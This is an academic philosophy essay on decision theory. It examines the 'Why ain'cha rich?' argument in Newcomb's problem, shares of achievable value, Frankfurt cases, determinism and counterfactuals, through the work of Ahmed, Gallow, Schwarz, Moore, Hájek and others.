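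Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, gives a stronger reply in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*. He identifies four decision problems that the example might describe and argues that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each. As Weatherson (2024) summarises it in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, Ahmed's complaint is that the two players are not in equivalent situations when they decide whether to look. Each knows how she will choose later, and they will choose differently.

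This amounts to an opportunity defence for evidentialists. If we hold the later choice fixed, the evidentialist can choose at the start between losing $1,000 on average and losing $2,000, and she takes the better option. If we let both choices vary, she could have gained $1,000. Whether she wasted an opportunity therefore depends on whether we hold her future behaviour fixed.

Weatherson thinks the complaint proves too much, because the players in Newcomb's problem also differ in what they expect. The one-boxer expects the opaque box to hold a million, and the two-boxer expects it to be empty. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the taunt about riches was unfair too. This reply is good but incomplete, because the players in Newcomb's problem agree about what each choice would be evidence for. In Wells's game they disagree about that at the first stage, since looking means an average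 loss of $2,000 for one and an average gain of $1,000 for the other.

### Wealth and wealth creation

*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2019) presents the dispute as a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box on a game show, and Chloe, who takes both. In this version, the transparent box contains $10,000 and the predictor is right 90% of the time. Erica calculates that someone who always chose as she did would average $900,000, compared with $110,000 for someone who always chose as Chloe did. Chloe can't blame her poverty on bad luck, because it was predictable.

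Chloe tries an example like Bluecomb. In an earlier round, Fred saw $100 in one cup and $10 in another and took only the $100, while Erica saw an empty cup and took the $10. Fred ended up richer, but nobody thinks he chose well. Erica replies that she and Fred faced different choices because they had different evidence. She and Chloe had the same options, evidence and values, so comparing the two of them is fair.

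Chloe then looks for a way to give herself and Erica equal opportunities over a long series of games. She first proposes to fix how often the million is in the box by using its overall probability. But that probability depends on how likely she is to take both boxes, falling from 90% if she never does to 10% if she always does. She next proposes to hold her own series fixed and ask how Erica would have done in it. The million would be there 10% of the time, so Erica would average $100,000 and Chloe $110,000.

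A game with two doors is a counterexample to this proposal. A predictor who is 80% reliable puts $100 behind whichever door she expects the player not to open. Someone who always opens the black door averages $20, but would have averaged $80 by always opening the white door in the same series of games. The same is true with the colours swapped, so both choices fail Chloe's test. Chloe considers choosing a door at random, but she still averages $20 if the predictor can foresee the result.

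Chloe ends by giving up the common series. She lets each player keep her own and measures how much the player wasted in it. Her loss is the average the other option would have brought minus the average she actually gets:

| Choice | Average received | Average from the other option in the same series | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $900,000 | $910,000 | $10,000 |
| Both boxes | $110,000 | $100,000 | −$10,000 |
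| Either door | $20 | $80 | $60 |
| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

Chloe now thinks a choice is irrational if the other option has a smaller loss. Either door is permissible because each wastes $60, but taking one box avoidably wastes $10,000. She concludes that wealth is not a sign of rationality, because it mixes what the world provided with what the player added. The sign is wealth creation, which is the negative of the loss.

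With two options, Chloe's wealth creation is exactly twice the score that Wedgwood's benchmark theory gives, so the two always agree. Wealth creation is a difference, and using a ratio instead can change which option comes out ahead. In the envelope game, Y always contains $20, while X contains $100 if the predictor (90% reliable) expected the player to take Y and nothing otherwise. Chloe takes X because it has the smaller loss. One ratio method, added here, calculates the player's winnings as a share of the larger envelope's contents and averages that share over the predictor's two possible forecasts. It favours Y, by 0.28 to 0.1. Dividing the averages in the table instead favours X, which yields half of the best average in its series, while Y yields two ninths. "Make the most of your opportunities" is therefore not a definite instruction until it specifies how to compare the result with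 what was achievable.

Erica objects that someone who takes Y gets $20 every time while Chloe averages $10, and asks her original question again. Chloe answers that rational people can predictably end up worse off. Her answer is consistent, but her rule has a further problem. Taking Y has a large loss because it is evidence that X contains $100, which she would miss. Taking X has a small loss because it is evidence that there is little to miss. Chloe therefore prefers the choice that indicates poorer opportunities, much as Ada would raise her share by digging up her orchard. Unlike Ada, Chloe wouldn't be destroying anything, since her choice has no effect on what the envelopes contain. But if she treats the news her choice brings as irrelevant to her prospects, it is hard to see why she should welcome the news that she has less to miss.

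### Frankfurt cases

The opportunity defence also depends on what it means to have an opportunity. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, argues that many philosophers already use the word in a way that undermines the defence. In 1969, Harry Frankfurt attacked the principle that we are responsible for something only if we could have done otherwise. In his examples, Black is ready to make Jones do something but never intervenes, because Jones does it on his own. Jones seems responsible even though he had no alternative.

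Ahmed starts from an example of this kind and changes it a little at a time:

1. Jones can vote for McCain by pressing M or for Obama by pressing O. A certain pattern always appears in his brain a few seconds before he decides to press M, and sometimes appears when he doesn't. If a chip detects the pattern, Black makes him choose Obama. The pattern never appears, and Jones votes for Obama on his own. On the usual view, he had no opportunity to vote for McCain.
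2. The chip only records the pattern, and Black can do nothing about it. Jones now has an opportunity to vote for McCain.
3. Black can't interfere with Jones, but if the chip detects the pattern he reprograms the machine so that both buttons record a vote for Obama. Jones has an opportunity to press M, but not to vote for McCain.
4. The machine pays money instead. Pressing O pays $1,000 and pressing M pays nothing. If the chip detects the pattern, Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an extra $1,000,000. Jones knows all this, presses O and gets $1,000.

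The last case is a Newcomb problem. O corresponds to taking both boxes, and Black has already acted or not acted by the time Jones chooses. As in the third case, Jones has an opportunity to press M, and Black has made sure that nobody presses M without getting the million. Jones can therefore get the million, so he can't plead that he never had the chance.

On this view of opportunity, at least $1,000,000 was achievable, so Jones's share is at most 0.001. If we hold Black's inaction fixed, Jones's share is 1.

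The causalist's best reply, which Ahmed himself sets out, is to define an opportunity by what would have happened if Jones had chosen differently and everything his choice doesn't cause had stayed the same. The pattern had not appeared, so Jones would have got nothing if he had pressed M. He therefore had an opportunity to press M and miss the million, but no opportunity to get it. But the same definition implies that Jones could have voted for McCain after all in the first case, because Black wasn't interfering there either.

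Ahmed accepts this, and claims only that if Jones lacks the opportunity in the first case, then he has one in the last. The causalist can accept that consequence without giving up every Frankfurt case. In Frankfurt's original version, Black waits until Jones has decided and then forces him to comply if necessary. In that version, Jones has no opportunity to do otherwise on either definition.

But Ahmed thinks the original version suggests that lacking an opportunity in the causalist's sense may not excuse anyone, since Jones is still responsible for his vote. He adds a moral example from William MacAskill, in which the transparent box contains a stick of gum and the opaque box may contain a wish that would save a million terminally ill children. Ahmed thinks it is reasonable to blame someone who takes both boxes.

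Neither example settles the matter. Jones is responsible for his vote because he wanted to cast it, but the two-boxer wanted the million and denies that she gave it up. In the other example, taking the gum doesn't cause a child's death, whether or not the wish is in the box. Anyone who blames the person who takes the gum seems to be relying on the same intuition that favours one-boxing, with higher stakes.

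### Testing theories instead of acts

Greene suggests that the two sides are running different experiments. He thinks a decision theorist should work like a drug researcher, changing one thing and observing the effect. If we change only the act and hold fixed everything it doesn't cause, people who take both boxes end up $1,000 richer. If we instead change the decision theory people follow, the prediction changes too, and those whose theory recommends one box end up far richer. Greene favours testing theories, and he thinks it odd to treat rationality as a handicap after setting aside differences in ability, belief and luck.

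This is the same benchmark that gave the two-boxer a share of 0.001, except that it applies to theories instead of dispositions. It is also causal, because the theory a person follows affects the prediction. Greene can therefore recommend taking one box without adopting EDT, and he disagrees with EDT in two kinds of case.

In the smoking lesion problem, a condition causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Neither smoking nor the decision theory behind the choice affects who has the condition. Someone who enjoys smoking should therefore smoke, even though smokers get cancer more often.

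The other case is a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. An agent gains $1,000 by taking both boxes whether or not they see the million, so both EDT and CDT recommend taking both. Followers of either theory therefore usually find the large box empty. A theory that recommends taking only the large box, even when its contents are visible, usually gets its followers the million.

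Wells describes a related game in which players may look inside the opaque box or pay a fee to choose without looking. An evidentialist would pay up to $799,000 not to look, because she knows that if she looked, she would take both boxes. People who look and then take only one box do better than she does. Wells calls their theory insane, but Greene takes their success as a reason to look for a theory like it.

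The best objection is that the experiment compares theories rather than acts. According to Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?*, everyone agrees that if you could choose before the prediction what kind of person to be, you should choose to be a one-boxer. CDT recommends this too. But nobody in Newcomb's problem has that choice, because the predictor has already made her prediction. A theory may be worth having even though some of the acts it recommends are mistakes. To get from the best theory to the best act, Greene needs the extra premise that rationality shouldn't be a handicap, and Lewis would deny it.

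Greene's experiment also has to start at a particular time. He grants that if the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, the agent's decision theory can't have influenced it. He says such a case tests whatever produced the agent, not the agent's rationality. Two people could then face the same boxes with the same beliefs about the predictor's reliability but have different achievable value because one forecast was older than the other. Ben's share had the same weakness, since it depended on when he started counting.

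Greene also excludes games that reward or punish people for the theory they hold instead of for what they choose or can be expected to choose. A demon who kills causalists is no argument against CDT, just as a drug isn't useless because someone poisoned the patients who took it. The restriction is sensible, but a causalist will object that Newcomb's predictor does much the same to her. Greene replies that the predictor would treat anyone expected to take both boxes the same way, whatever their theory. He examines three theories of the kind he wants, by David Gauthier, Edward McClennen and Christopher Meacham, and finds none of them fully satisfactory.

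### What counts as the same choice

The riches argument also gives unstable results when we apply it to other games. Weatherson describes one in which a player sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down." A demon, who has correctly predicted the player's plan but can't see the coin, then guesses how it landed. The player's payoffs are as follows:

| Coin | Announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
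|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

The demon wants to guess correctly, and guesses at random if he learns nothing from the announcement. Everyone should say "Up" on heads. On tails, an evidentialist reasons that if she says "Down," the demon will have expected it and will guess tails, which gives her 44. If she says "Up," he will have expected that and will guess at random, which gives her 34 on average, so she says "Down." But the demon can then tell from her announcement how the coin landed, so she gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42. Someone who follows Gallow's rule says "Up" either way, so the demon learns nothing and she averages 127.

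If the riches argument is sound, this game refutes EDT. Weatherson concludes instead that the argument proves too much. The result depends almost entirely on the payoff of 400, and evidentialists would do better if it were less than 60. Yet that payoff has no bearing on either theory's recommendation when the coin lands tails, the only case in which the two disagree. Both theories evaluate choices only by what can still happen, while the riches argument evaluates theories by how good it would have been to adopt them at the start. Weatherson allows that defenders of Greene's kind of theory, which applies the same standard, can use the argument consistently.

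An evidentialist can reply that we should compare only people with the same evidence. Among players who have seen tails, those who say "Down" do better, with 44 against 34. Schwarz finds the same argument in Ahmed's treatment of a case from Frank Arntzenius. In that case, the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. A perfect predictor tells each bettor beforehand whether her bet will win.

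If the bettor hears that her bet will win, the Red Sox bet pays $2 and the Yankees bet pays $1. If she hears that it will lose, she loses $1 on the Red Sox or $2 on the Yankees. EDT therefore recommends the Red Sox every time, for an average loss of 70 cents, while CDT recommends the Yankees, for an average gain of 70 cents. In *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’* (2012), Ahmed and Huw Price object that the example is subtly incoherent. Ahmed also argues that a bettor who has heard the prediction can't foresee doing worse with the Red Sox, because her evidence already includes whether she will win.

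Schwarz grants this sense of "foresee" but asks why it should be the one that counts. EDT scores a choice by what the agent can expect, given her evidence and the fact that she makes that choice, so anyone who argues from such scores already assumes EDT. He holds that two people face the same choice only if all the relevant facts outside their control are the same. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box must then have the same contents for both people, and a two-boxer always gets $1,000 more than a one-boxer. He admits that he can't justify this view without begging the question either, and concludes that arguments from riches always beg it.

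If he is right, we can't learn from results how much was achievable, because we have to decide what to hold fixed before we can say whose results to compare. His rule of holding fixed whatever is outside the agent's control gives a clear answer when the only fact in question is what is in a box. It is much less clear what the rule leaves open if the agent's choice was itself caused by events before she was born.

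## The argument from determinism

If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature had already settled that Ada would leave her trees unpruned. She controls neither of them, so under Schwarz's rule we hold both fixed when we ask how much she could have harvested. But as he points out in *Decision-making under determinism*, we can't hold both fixed and still vary her choice, because together they entail it. So there seems to be no alternative harvest to compare hers with.

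The objection to achievable value has three premises:

1. The achievable value is the highest value among the outcomes the agent can bring about.
2. An agent can bring about only what is compatible with the actual past and the actual laws of nature.
3. In a deterministic world, exactly one future is compatible with them.

In a deterministic world, the agent can bring about only the actual outcome, so the achievable value is the value she got.

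Premise 3 is true by definition, and premise 1 only spells out what it means for an option to be available. Premise 2 is harder to assess, because it depends on the meaning of "can". The argument is consistent with pruning being useful. Even in a deterministic world, pruned trees may yield 40 tonnes more than unpruned ones, and Clara, whose orchard is just like Ada's, may have harvested 100 tonnes because she pruned hers. The argument concludes only that Ada was never able to do the same.

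### Full marks for everyone

If the agent obtained a value of x, then x is also the best and the worst value she could have obtained. Her share is x/x, which is 1 unless x is zero, in which case it is undefined. Her regret is x − x = 0. The range measure becomes (x − x)/(x − x), or 0/0. In the following table, Dan has a third orchard of the same kind and let all his trees die:

| | Harvest | Share if all three could have pruned | Share by the argument | Regret by the argument | Range measure by the argument |
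|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0/0 |
| Ada | 60 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0/0 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 0/0 | 0 | 0/0 |

Clara was careful and Ada was careless, but they get the same score on every measure. Dan's share is undefined only because his harvest was zero. If he had saved one tree, he would have a perfect score too. An investor who lost 10 would also get a perfect score, since −10/−10 = 1.

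The argument also affects Newcomb's problem. In a deterministic world, a one-boxer who left $1,000 behind could use Lewis's defence of the two-boxer and say that she never had the option of taking both boxes. If this defence applies to every result, it can't show that either the one-boxer or the two-boxer chose better.

Someone who adopted the share as her utility function and accepted all three premises would have no reason to prefer one future to another. Even if she didn't know which future was coming, she would know that her share would be 1, provided that future's value wasn't zero.

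### The same problem in the choice rule

Outcome-based utility avoids part of this problem. Clara's 100 tonnes are still worth more than Ada's 60, and a bank can rank them by their harvests. But to choose by expected utility, Ada has to compare pruning with not pruning. If she can't prune, she has only one option, which has both the highest and the lowest expected utility.

Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, makes a similar point about objective consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Read literally, the view compares the consequences of several acts, but only the act that the agent performs has consequences. That act "trivially has the best consequences—and the worst!" This problem arises whether or not determinism is true. The obvious fix is to compare the consequences that each act *would* have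 if the agent performed it, but premise 2 implies that in a deterministic world the agent could not have performed any other act.

In the forum post *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris_Leong (2019) gives an example of a problem whose description leaves only one possible act. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an agent who sees the million will certainly take one box, because a perfect predictor would otherwise have left the million out. If we ask what he should do, the only answer is the act that fits the description. Chris_Leong adds that describing any agent and his surroundings down to the atom would also leave only one possible act.

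In *Causal decision theory and determinism*, Pruss (2010) turns this into an argument against determinism. He imagines Fred, who wants the best for you and knows everything except what you will choose and what your choice will cause. Ideally, you would make the choice that Fred would be most pleased to hear about. If K is everything he knows, you should prefer A to B when the expected value is higher given A and K than given B and K. But K includes the past and the laws, which in a deterministic world rule out all but one option. For Ada, Fred would have to calculate the expected harvest both given that she prunes and given that she doesn't. For the option that K rules out, the usual formula for conditional probability again divides zero by zero.

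Pruss concludes that anyone who is certain of determinism cannot consistently deliberate. He argues that if we can choose rationally without being wrong about the basic structure of reality, then determinism is false. That is a strong conclusion about physics to draw from a formula for choosing, and it seems more likely that the formula holds too many facts fixed. Ada needs to know about her soil and the price of apples, but she doesn't need to hold fixed the state of her own brain in January. If K leaves that out, both expected values are defined. The difficulty is finding a principled reason for leaving out some facts and not others.

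The argument from determinism threatens the definition of utility only if utility is a share of achievable value, but it threatens the theory of options on either definition. An outcome-based theorist who uses it against the share has to explain how Ada can compare pruning with not pruning, and that explanation may well also show that 100 tonnes was achievable. The share does require something more, because Ada chooses in February, before she knows what she will do, and the bank grades her in October, when everyone knows what she did. If options are the actions an agent hasn't ruled out, Ada has two in February, but the bank has to use what she knew then to count the second.

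### Moore on "could"

The philosopher G. E. Moore faced this problem in *Ethics* (1912). He starts from a theory on which a voluntary act is right if nothing else the agent could have done, had he chosen, would have caused more pleasure, and wrong otherwise. Moore doesn't use a ratio or a measure of regret, but if pleasure is the value, the right acts on this theory are those with zero regret. By the argument from determinism, every act would then be right.

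Moore thinks that anyone who holds both that no one could ever have acted otherwise and that right and wrong depend on what we can do must conclude that no act is right or wrong. Gitlesen (2016) reports an argument by Derek Parfit that if we are never required to do what our motives make impossible, and determinism is true, then no act is wrong. Haji and Lockie, whom Elzein discusses in *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation*, argue that determinism rules out all obligations. So it isn't obvious that everyone deserves full marks if nobody had an alternative. Perhaps nobody deserves a mark at all, in which case the range measure's undefined 0/0 would be a better result than the share's 1.

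Moore's own answer is that "could" has more than one meaning. He could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning, but he could not have run two miles in five, and it would be absurd to deny the difference just because he did neither. Similarly, suppose a ship that can steam at 20 knots and another that can steam at no more than 15 both cross a bay at 15 knots. In the ordinary sense of "can", the faster ship achieved three quarters of its possible speed and the slower one all of it, as in the cases of Ada and Ben. By the argument from determinism, both ships score 1, even though the difference between them would matter to a buyer.

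Moore suggests that "I could have" often means "I should have, if I had chosen". Ada would have pruned her trees if she had chosen to, but Ben would not have harvested 100 tonnes from his small plot whatever he had chosen. Both statements can be true even if everything has a cause, and they give Ada a share of 0.6 and Ben a share of 1. Moore thinks the difference matters because blame and punishment can act on the will. A criminal would have avoided his crime if he had chosen to, but a sick man would not have avoided his disease by choosing to, so blame and punishment may prevent more crimes but not more diseases. Similarly, a low mark might get Ada to prune next year, but Ben already harvested as much as he could.

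The natural objection is that Ada could not have *chosen* to prune. Moore replies that people often could have chosen differently in two senses. In the first sense, they would have chosen differently if they had chosen to make that choice, for example by making an effort. In the second, it was possible that they would choose differently because nobody could know for certain beforehand that they wouldn't. The first sense raises the same question again, since one can ask whether Ada could have made the effort. The second depends on what people know, so it might no longer apply if a predictor had studied Ada's brain. Moore admits that many people will want more than this. He can't find a conclusive argument that they need it, and he remains in doubt.

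*Consequentialism and Free Will* defends a more recent version of his proposal, on which an agent could have done B instead of A if there is a decision such that, had she made it, she would have done B. The paper accepts that philosophers have universally rejected this as an account of what "could have" means in general. It argues that the standard objections fail when the phrase is used only to pick out the alternatives in a consequentialist test of right and wrong.

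### Predetermined and potential utility

In the post *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, Chris_Leong argued that once we fix exactly what happened, nothing else was possible, so we should look for alternatives in the agent's state of knowledge. A commenter replied that the absence of real alternatives follows trivially from determinism, but that only empirical evidence can show whether the world is deterministic. The commenter added that if the future is open, an agent can gain utility by choosing a better one, and if it isn't, the agent is stuck with "predetermined utility". On this view, someone who treats a decision as a way of finding out which world she is in gives up potential utility, much as one would expect a scientist to make less money than a businessman.

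Clara's harvest and Ada's can both be predetermined and still differ by 40 tonnes. The businessman probably does earn more than the scientist, but this could be just as true in a deterministic world, where some people's brains lead them to compare options carefully and others' don't. Another commenter asked how to build a decision-making program inside the Game of Life, a simple deterministic simulation that can contain working computers. The programmer has to decide how the program should treat the acts it won't perform, and knowing that it will perform only one doesn't help her decide.

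The first commenter wants an open future for the ability to choose which future happens. Indeterminism alone probably does not provide that ability.

### Chance is not control

Suppose the world isn't deterministic, and a random event in Ada's brain had a 10% chance of making her prune. Two futures were then compatible with the past and the laws of nature, so 100 tonnes were physically possible. But the random event was no more up to Ada than the state of the world a century ago. Premise 2 is about what an agent *can't* bring about, and it doesn't imply that she can bring about everything else.

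Elzein gives the example of a novice golfer who hits a hole in one on her first attempt. This shows that she is physically able to do it, but if it was a fluke she couldn't repeat, it was out of her control. Control seems to require that she would reliably succeed if she tried. By that standard, an expert golfer in a deterministic world has more control over her putts than a novice in a world full of chance.

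If we count every physically possible result as achievable anyway, the shares become absurdly small instead. Suppose Ada could have bought a lottery ticket whose prize would have paid for a million tonnes of apples. Her 60 tonnes are then a share of 0.00006, and Clara's 100 tonnes are hardly better. Philosophy Now's *The Impossibility of Maximizing Good Consequences* argues that if the alternatives include such lucky ones, it will almost never be true that someone did the objectively right thing. Getting a whole series of acts right is even less likely. If someone picked at random from ten options each day, their chance of picking the luckiest one every day for a week would be one in ten million.

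Physical possibility is therefore a poor test of what was achievable. It gives almost everyone a perfect score in a deterministic world and a score near zero in one with enough chance, and neither score reflects how well Ada ran her orchard.

Chance also makes it harder to say what an unchosen option would have yielded. Suppose Ada sells her crop for 40 and turns down a buyer who offered 100 if a coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. Nobody tosses the coin. Her share of the best achievable value is 0.4 if it would have landed heads and 1 if it would have landed tails. As Gallow explains, the earliest versions of causal decision theory assume that there is always a definite answer about which outcome an option would have had. Lewis and Brian Skyrms assume only that the chances are definite. On their assumption, we could divide 40 by the best expected value, 50, to get a share of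 0.8, or average the two possible shares to get 0.7.

### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose you help an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub. It isn't true that a coin tossed after a visit to the pub would have landed heads, nor that it would have landed tails. Hájek thinks both claims are false. Followers of Robert Stalnaker would call them indeterminate, but they agree that neither is true. Hájek argues that the coin is typical. The same goes for which sperm would have fertilised which egg, and so for which people would have existed afterwards. There may then be no fact about the total value that would have followed if you had gone to the pub.

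The PhilPapers entry *Objective and Subjective Consequentialism* states that if determinism is true, each act has only one possible outcome. Hájek replies that "if you had gone to the pub" doesn't specify how you would have gone. You might have arrived 17 or 18 milliseconds after a certain second, and a difference that small could change who is born and lead to a wonderful future instead of a terrible one. Even a complete description of your arrival would not determine a single outcome, because what follows also depends on the state of the rest of the world at that moment.

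Even if there were a fact about what would follow from each exact arrival time, and God told you what it was, you would still be too clumsy to arrive at the 17th millisecond rather than the 18th. Hájek concludes that these exact arrivals aren't options, because an option has to be something you can decide on. Consequentialists therefore face a dilemma, since "going to the pub" is an option with no definite long-term outcome, while an act specified to the millisecond may have a definite outcome but isn't an option.

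Clumsiness is a particular problem for achievable value because achievable value is a maximum. In an invented case, arriving at the pub at the 17th millisecond leads to a future worth 1,000, and arriving at the 18th leads to one worth −1,000. If arriving at an exact millisecond counts as an option, the achievable value is 1,000, and someone who stays away is judged to have missed a result that she could have reached only by luck. If only "going to the pub" counts as an option, the achievable value can't be 1,000, but no single number replaces it.

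Ada's orchard is an easier case. Hájek accepts that ordinary claims about short-term, not too specific consequences are common sense, and "pruning would have yielded about 100 tonnes" is one such claim. He thinks even these claims are mostly false, since something unexpected might always have happened, but he admits this view is surprising. A share of this year's harvest is therefore much safer than a share of everything Ada cares about until the end of time.

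He recommends replacing claims about what would happen with claims about chances. His example is a psychopath who thinks of connecting a doomsday device that will go off if a fair coin lands heads. It isn't true that billions of people *would* die if he connected it, so explaining why the act is wrong requires a theory that weights each result by its chance, given the act. Vessel, in *What Objective Consequentialism Must Be Like*, also argues that consequentialists need probabilities even if determinism is true, for reasons unrelated to human ignorance. The achievable value would then be the highest expected value among the available acts, as in the calculation that gave Ada a share of 0.8 for her sale.

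Hájek holds that a result can have a chance given an act even when the act itself has no defined chance. This gives unchosen acts a value, but it doesn't show that the agent could have performed them. Pruning may therefore have an expected yield of 100 tonnes in a deterministic world. Someone who accepts premise 2 will agree, but add that Ada was still unable to prune.

Pruss accepts that determinism would leave only one option open, but denies that the world is deterministic. Those who follow Moore deny premise 2. They hold that Ada could have pruned, though something about the past or the laws would then have been different, and they disagree about which. Sandgren and Williamson keep Lewis's version of CDT, but propose that rational agents ignore, when deliberating, outcomes that the agents think would involve breaking a law of nature. Other replies reject premise 1. They measure achievable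 value over the acts that the agent hasn't ruled out, or over the possible outputs of her decision procedure, including any that the past and the laws didn't allow.

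## Counterfactual alternatives in a deterministic world

One reply to the argument from determinism is that Ada's 100 tonnes were achievable because there is a fact about what she would have harvested if she had pruned. That fact holds even though the past and the laws of nature ruled out her pruning. Similarly, an engineer can correctly calculate how far a bridge would sag under a lorry even if the lorry was always going to take another road.

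Such a fact isn't enough by itself. Perhaps Ben would have harvested more than 10 tonnes if he had gone a year without sleep, but he would have fallen asleep whatever he decided. The reply therefore needs something like Moore's condition, that the agent would have done the act if she had chosen to. It also needs an account of what else would have been different if Ada had pruned.

### The laws or the past

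Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, presents the difficulty as four plausible claims that can't all be true. In Ada's case they are:

- If she had pruned, there would have been no violation of a law of nature.
- If she had pruned, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
- If she had pruned, something that is in fact true would have been false.
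- If two things would each have been true had she pruned, then anything that follows from them together would have been true as well.

In a deterministic world, the laws and the initial conditions together entail every truth, so if both were kept the same, nothing would depend on whether she pruned. Gallow thinks that accepting this would also ruin scientific explanation, which often relies on how one thing depends on another.

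Lewis gives up the claim about the laws. On his account, we find out what would have happened if Ada had pruned by considering the possible worlds most like ours in which she does. These match our world exactly until shortly before February. Then a small miracle occurs, such as a neuron firing that didn't fire in ours, and afterwards everything follows our laws again. Lewis thinks Ada was able to do something such that, if she had done it, a law would have been broken, but he doesn't think she could have broken a law herself. The violation would have happened before she pruned, so her pruning would not have caused it.

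In *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2014), Cian Dorr denies that the past would have been exactly the same if someone had acted differently. He argues that the laws would still have held, and that history would have differed all the way back, but only microscopically until shortly before the act. Counterfactuals that let the past vary with the present are called backtracking.

Too much backtracking can mislead us. McNamara borrows an example from Frank Jackson in which Fred stands on the edge of a roof and then steps back. One friend says that Fred would have died if he had jumped. Another replies that Fred would have jumped only if there had been a net, so he would have lived. Each friend is right about something, but only the first is talking about the effects of jumping. Dorr's backtracking is much more modest, since it changes how particles were arranged in the past without adding anything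 like a net.

Ada's share is 0.6 on both Lewis's and Dorr's accounts, because on both she would have harvested 100 tonnes. The two accounts can give different scores only if the agent cares about the laws of nature or the distant past, and Ahmed has devised bets that give an agent a reason to care about them.

### Betting on the past

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed imagines that Billy offers Suzie a choice of two bets on a proposition P. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is the proposition that the condition of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she will lower her hand. Suzie is certain that determinism is true and knows what P is.

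| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

Nothing she does now can affect the state of the world in 10 million BC, and Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether P is true or false. If she gives P a probability of p, CDT values Bet 1 at 11p − 1 and Bet 2 at 11p − 10, so it recommends Bet 1 for every value of p. But P is true if and only if she takes Bet 2, so she is certain to lose $1 if she takes Bet 1 and certain to gain $1 if she takes Bet 2. EDT therefore recommends Bet 2.

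The following scores for the two bettors are an added calculation:

| | Received | Best achievable, past fixed | Regret | Best achievable, laws fixed | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes Bet 1 | −$1 | −$1 | 0 | $1 | 2 |
| Takes Bet 2 | $1 | $10 | 9 | $1 | 0 |

If we hold the past fixed, as Lewis does, someone who took Bet 1 and was certain to lose has no regret, because P stays false and she would have lost $10 by switching. Someone who took Bet 2 and was certain to win has a regret of $9, because she would have won $10 by switching. The share of achievable value each obtains also ranks the loser higher. If both start with $20, the first takes home $19 of an achievable $19, and the second takes home $21 of an achievable $30, or 0.7. Outcome-based utility ranks the winner higher, and so does regret if we hold the laws fixed and let the past vary.

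The taker of Bet 1 could use the opportunity defence and say that she never had a chance to win, because P was false. This defence is hard to accept when P was false only because the past had led her to choose Bet 1.

Ahmed considers the objection that the case adds nothing to Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. He replies that many thoughtful people take both boxes even when the predictor is perfect, while everyone he has asked about Suzie, including the causalists, prefers Bet 2. Some causalists insist that CDT doesn't recommend Bet 1. He also points out that few sane people believe in perfect predictors, but many believe in determinism.

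Another objection is that the table shows four outcomes when only two can happen. If we cross out the other two, CDT recommends Bet 2. Ahmed answers that we can't cross them out under standard CDT. Before she decides, Suzie thinks P might be true. If it is, on Lewis's account she would win $10 by taking Bet 1, so CDT has to give that win some weight.

A causalist could instead say that Suzie's choice affects the past, on the view that causes are whatever an agent can use to control something. Ahmed replies that everything we do would then be a cause of its own causes, all the way back.

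Denying determinism doesn't help much either. Suppose Q is a fact about the distant past and, given the laws, Suzie is 80% confident that Q is true if she takes Bet 2 and 80% confident that it is false if she takes Bet 1. Bet 1 now pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise, and Bet 2 pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 otherwise. Bet 1 is still $2 better in each state, but on average it loses 20 cents while Bet 2 gains 20 cents.

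### Betting on the laws

The companion case is a bet on whether particular deterministic laws, L, are true. In McNamara's version, you are almost certain of L. One bet pays $1 if L is true, and the other pays $1 if it is false. Betting on L seems obviously right.

Suppose L is true and you bet on it, winning $1. On Lewis's account, if you had bet against L, a small miracle would have occurred, L would have been false, and you would still have won $1. Now suppose L is true and you bet against it, winning nothing. If you had bet on L, a miracle would have made L false, and you would still have won nothing. So both bets would have paid the same whenever L is true, while betting against L usually pays more if L is false. CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals therefore never favours betting on L, however strong the evidence for it.

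*Decision-making under determinism* describes how odd it would be for a scientist who believes L to defend signalling that L is false. She could tell a puzzled colleague that she had no alternative, because L would have been false if she had signalled that it was true.

If L is true and we let the laws vary, the person who bet on L gets $1, the most she could have had. The person who bet against L gets nothing, but she couldn't have had more either, so both have zero regret. Letting the laws vary was meant to avoid the conclusion that everyone scores the maximum, but here it leads to the same conclusion. If we hold the laws fixed instead, the person who bet against L could have had $1, so her regret is 1.

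Dorr's account therefore gives the intuitive answer about both bets, but other bets cause trouble for it. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, keeps Suzie's payoffs but changes the proposition. The new proposition is that the actual state of the world yesterday at noon, together with the laws, necessitates that she won't raise her hand. If we hold the laws fixed, whether this is true doesn't depend on what she does, so Bet 1 is again better in each state, even though it is again certain to lose.

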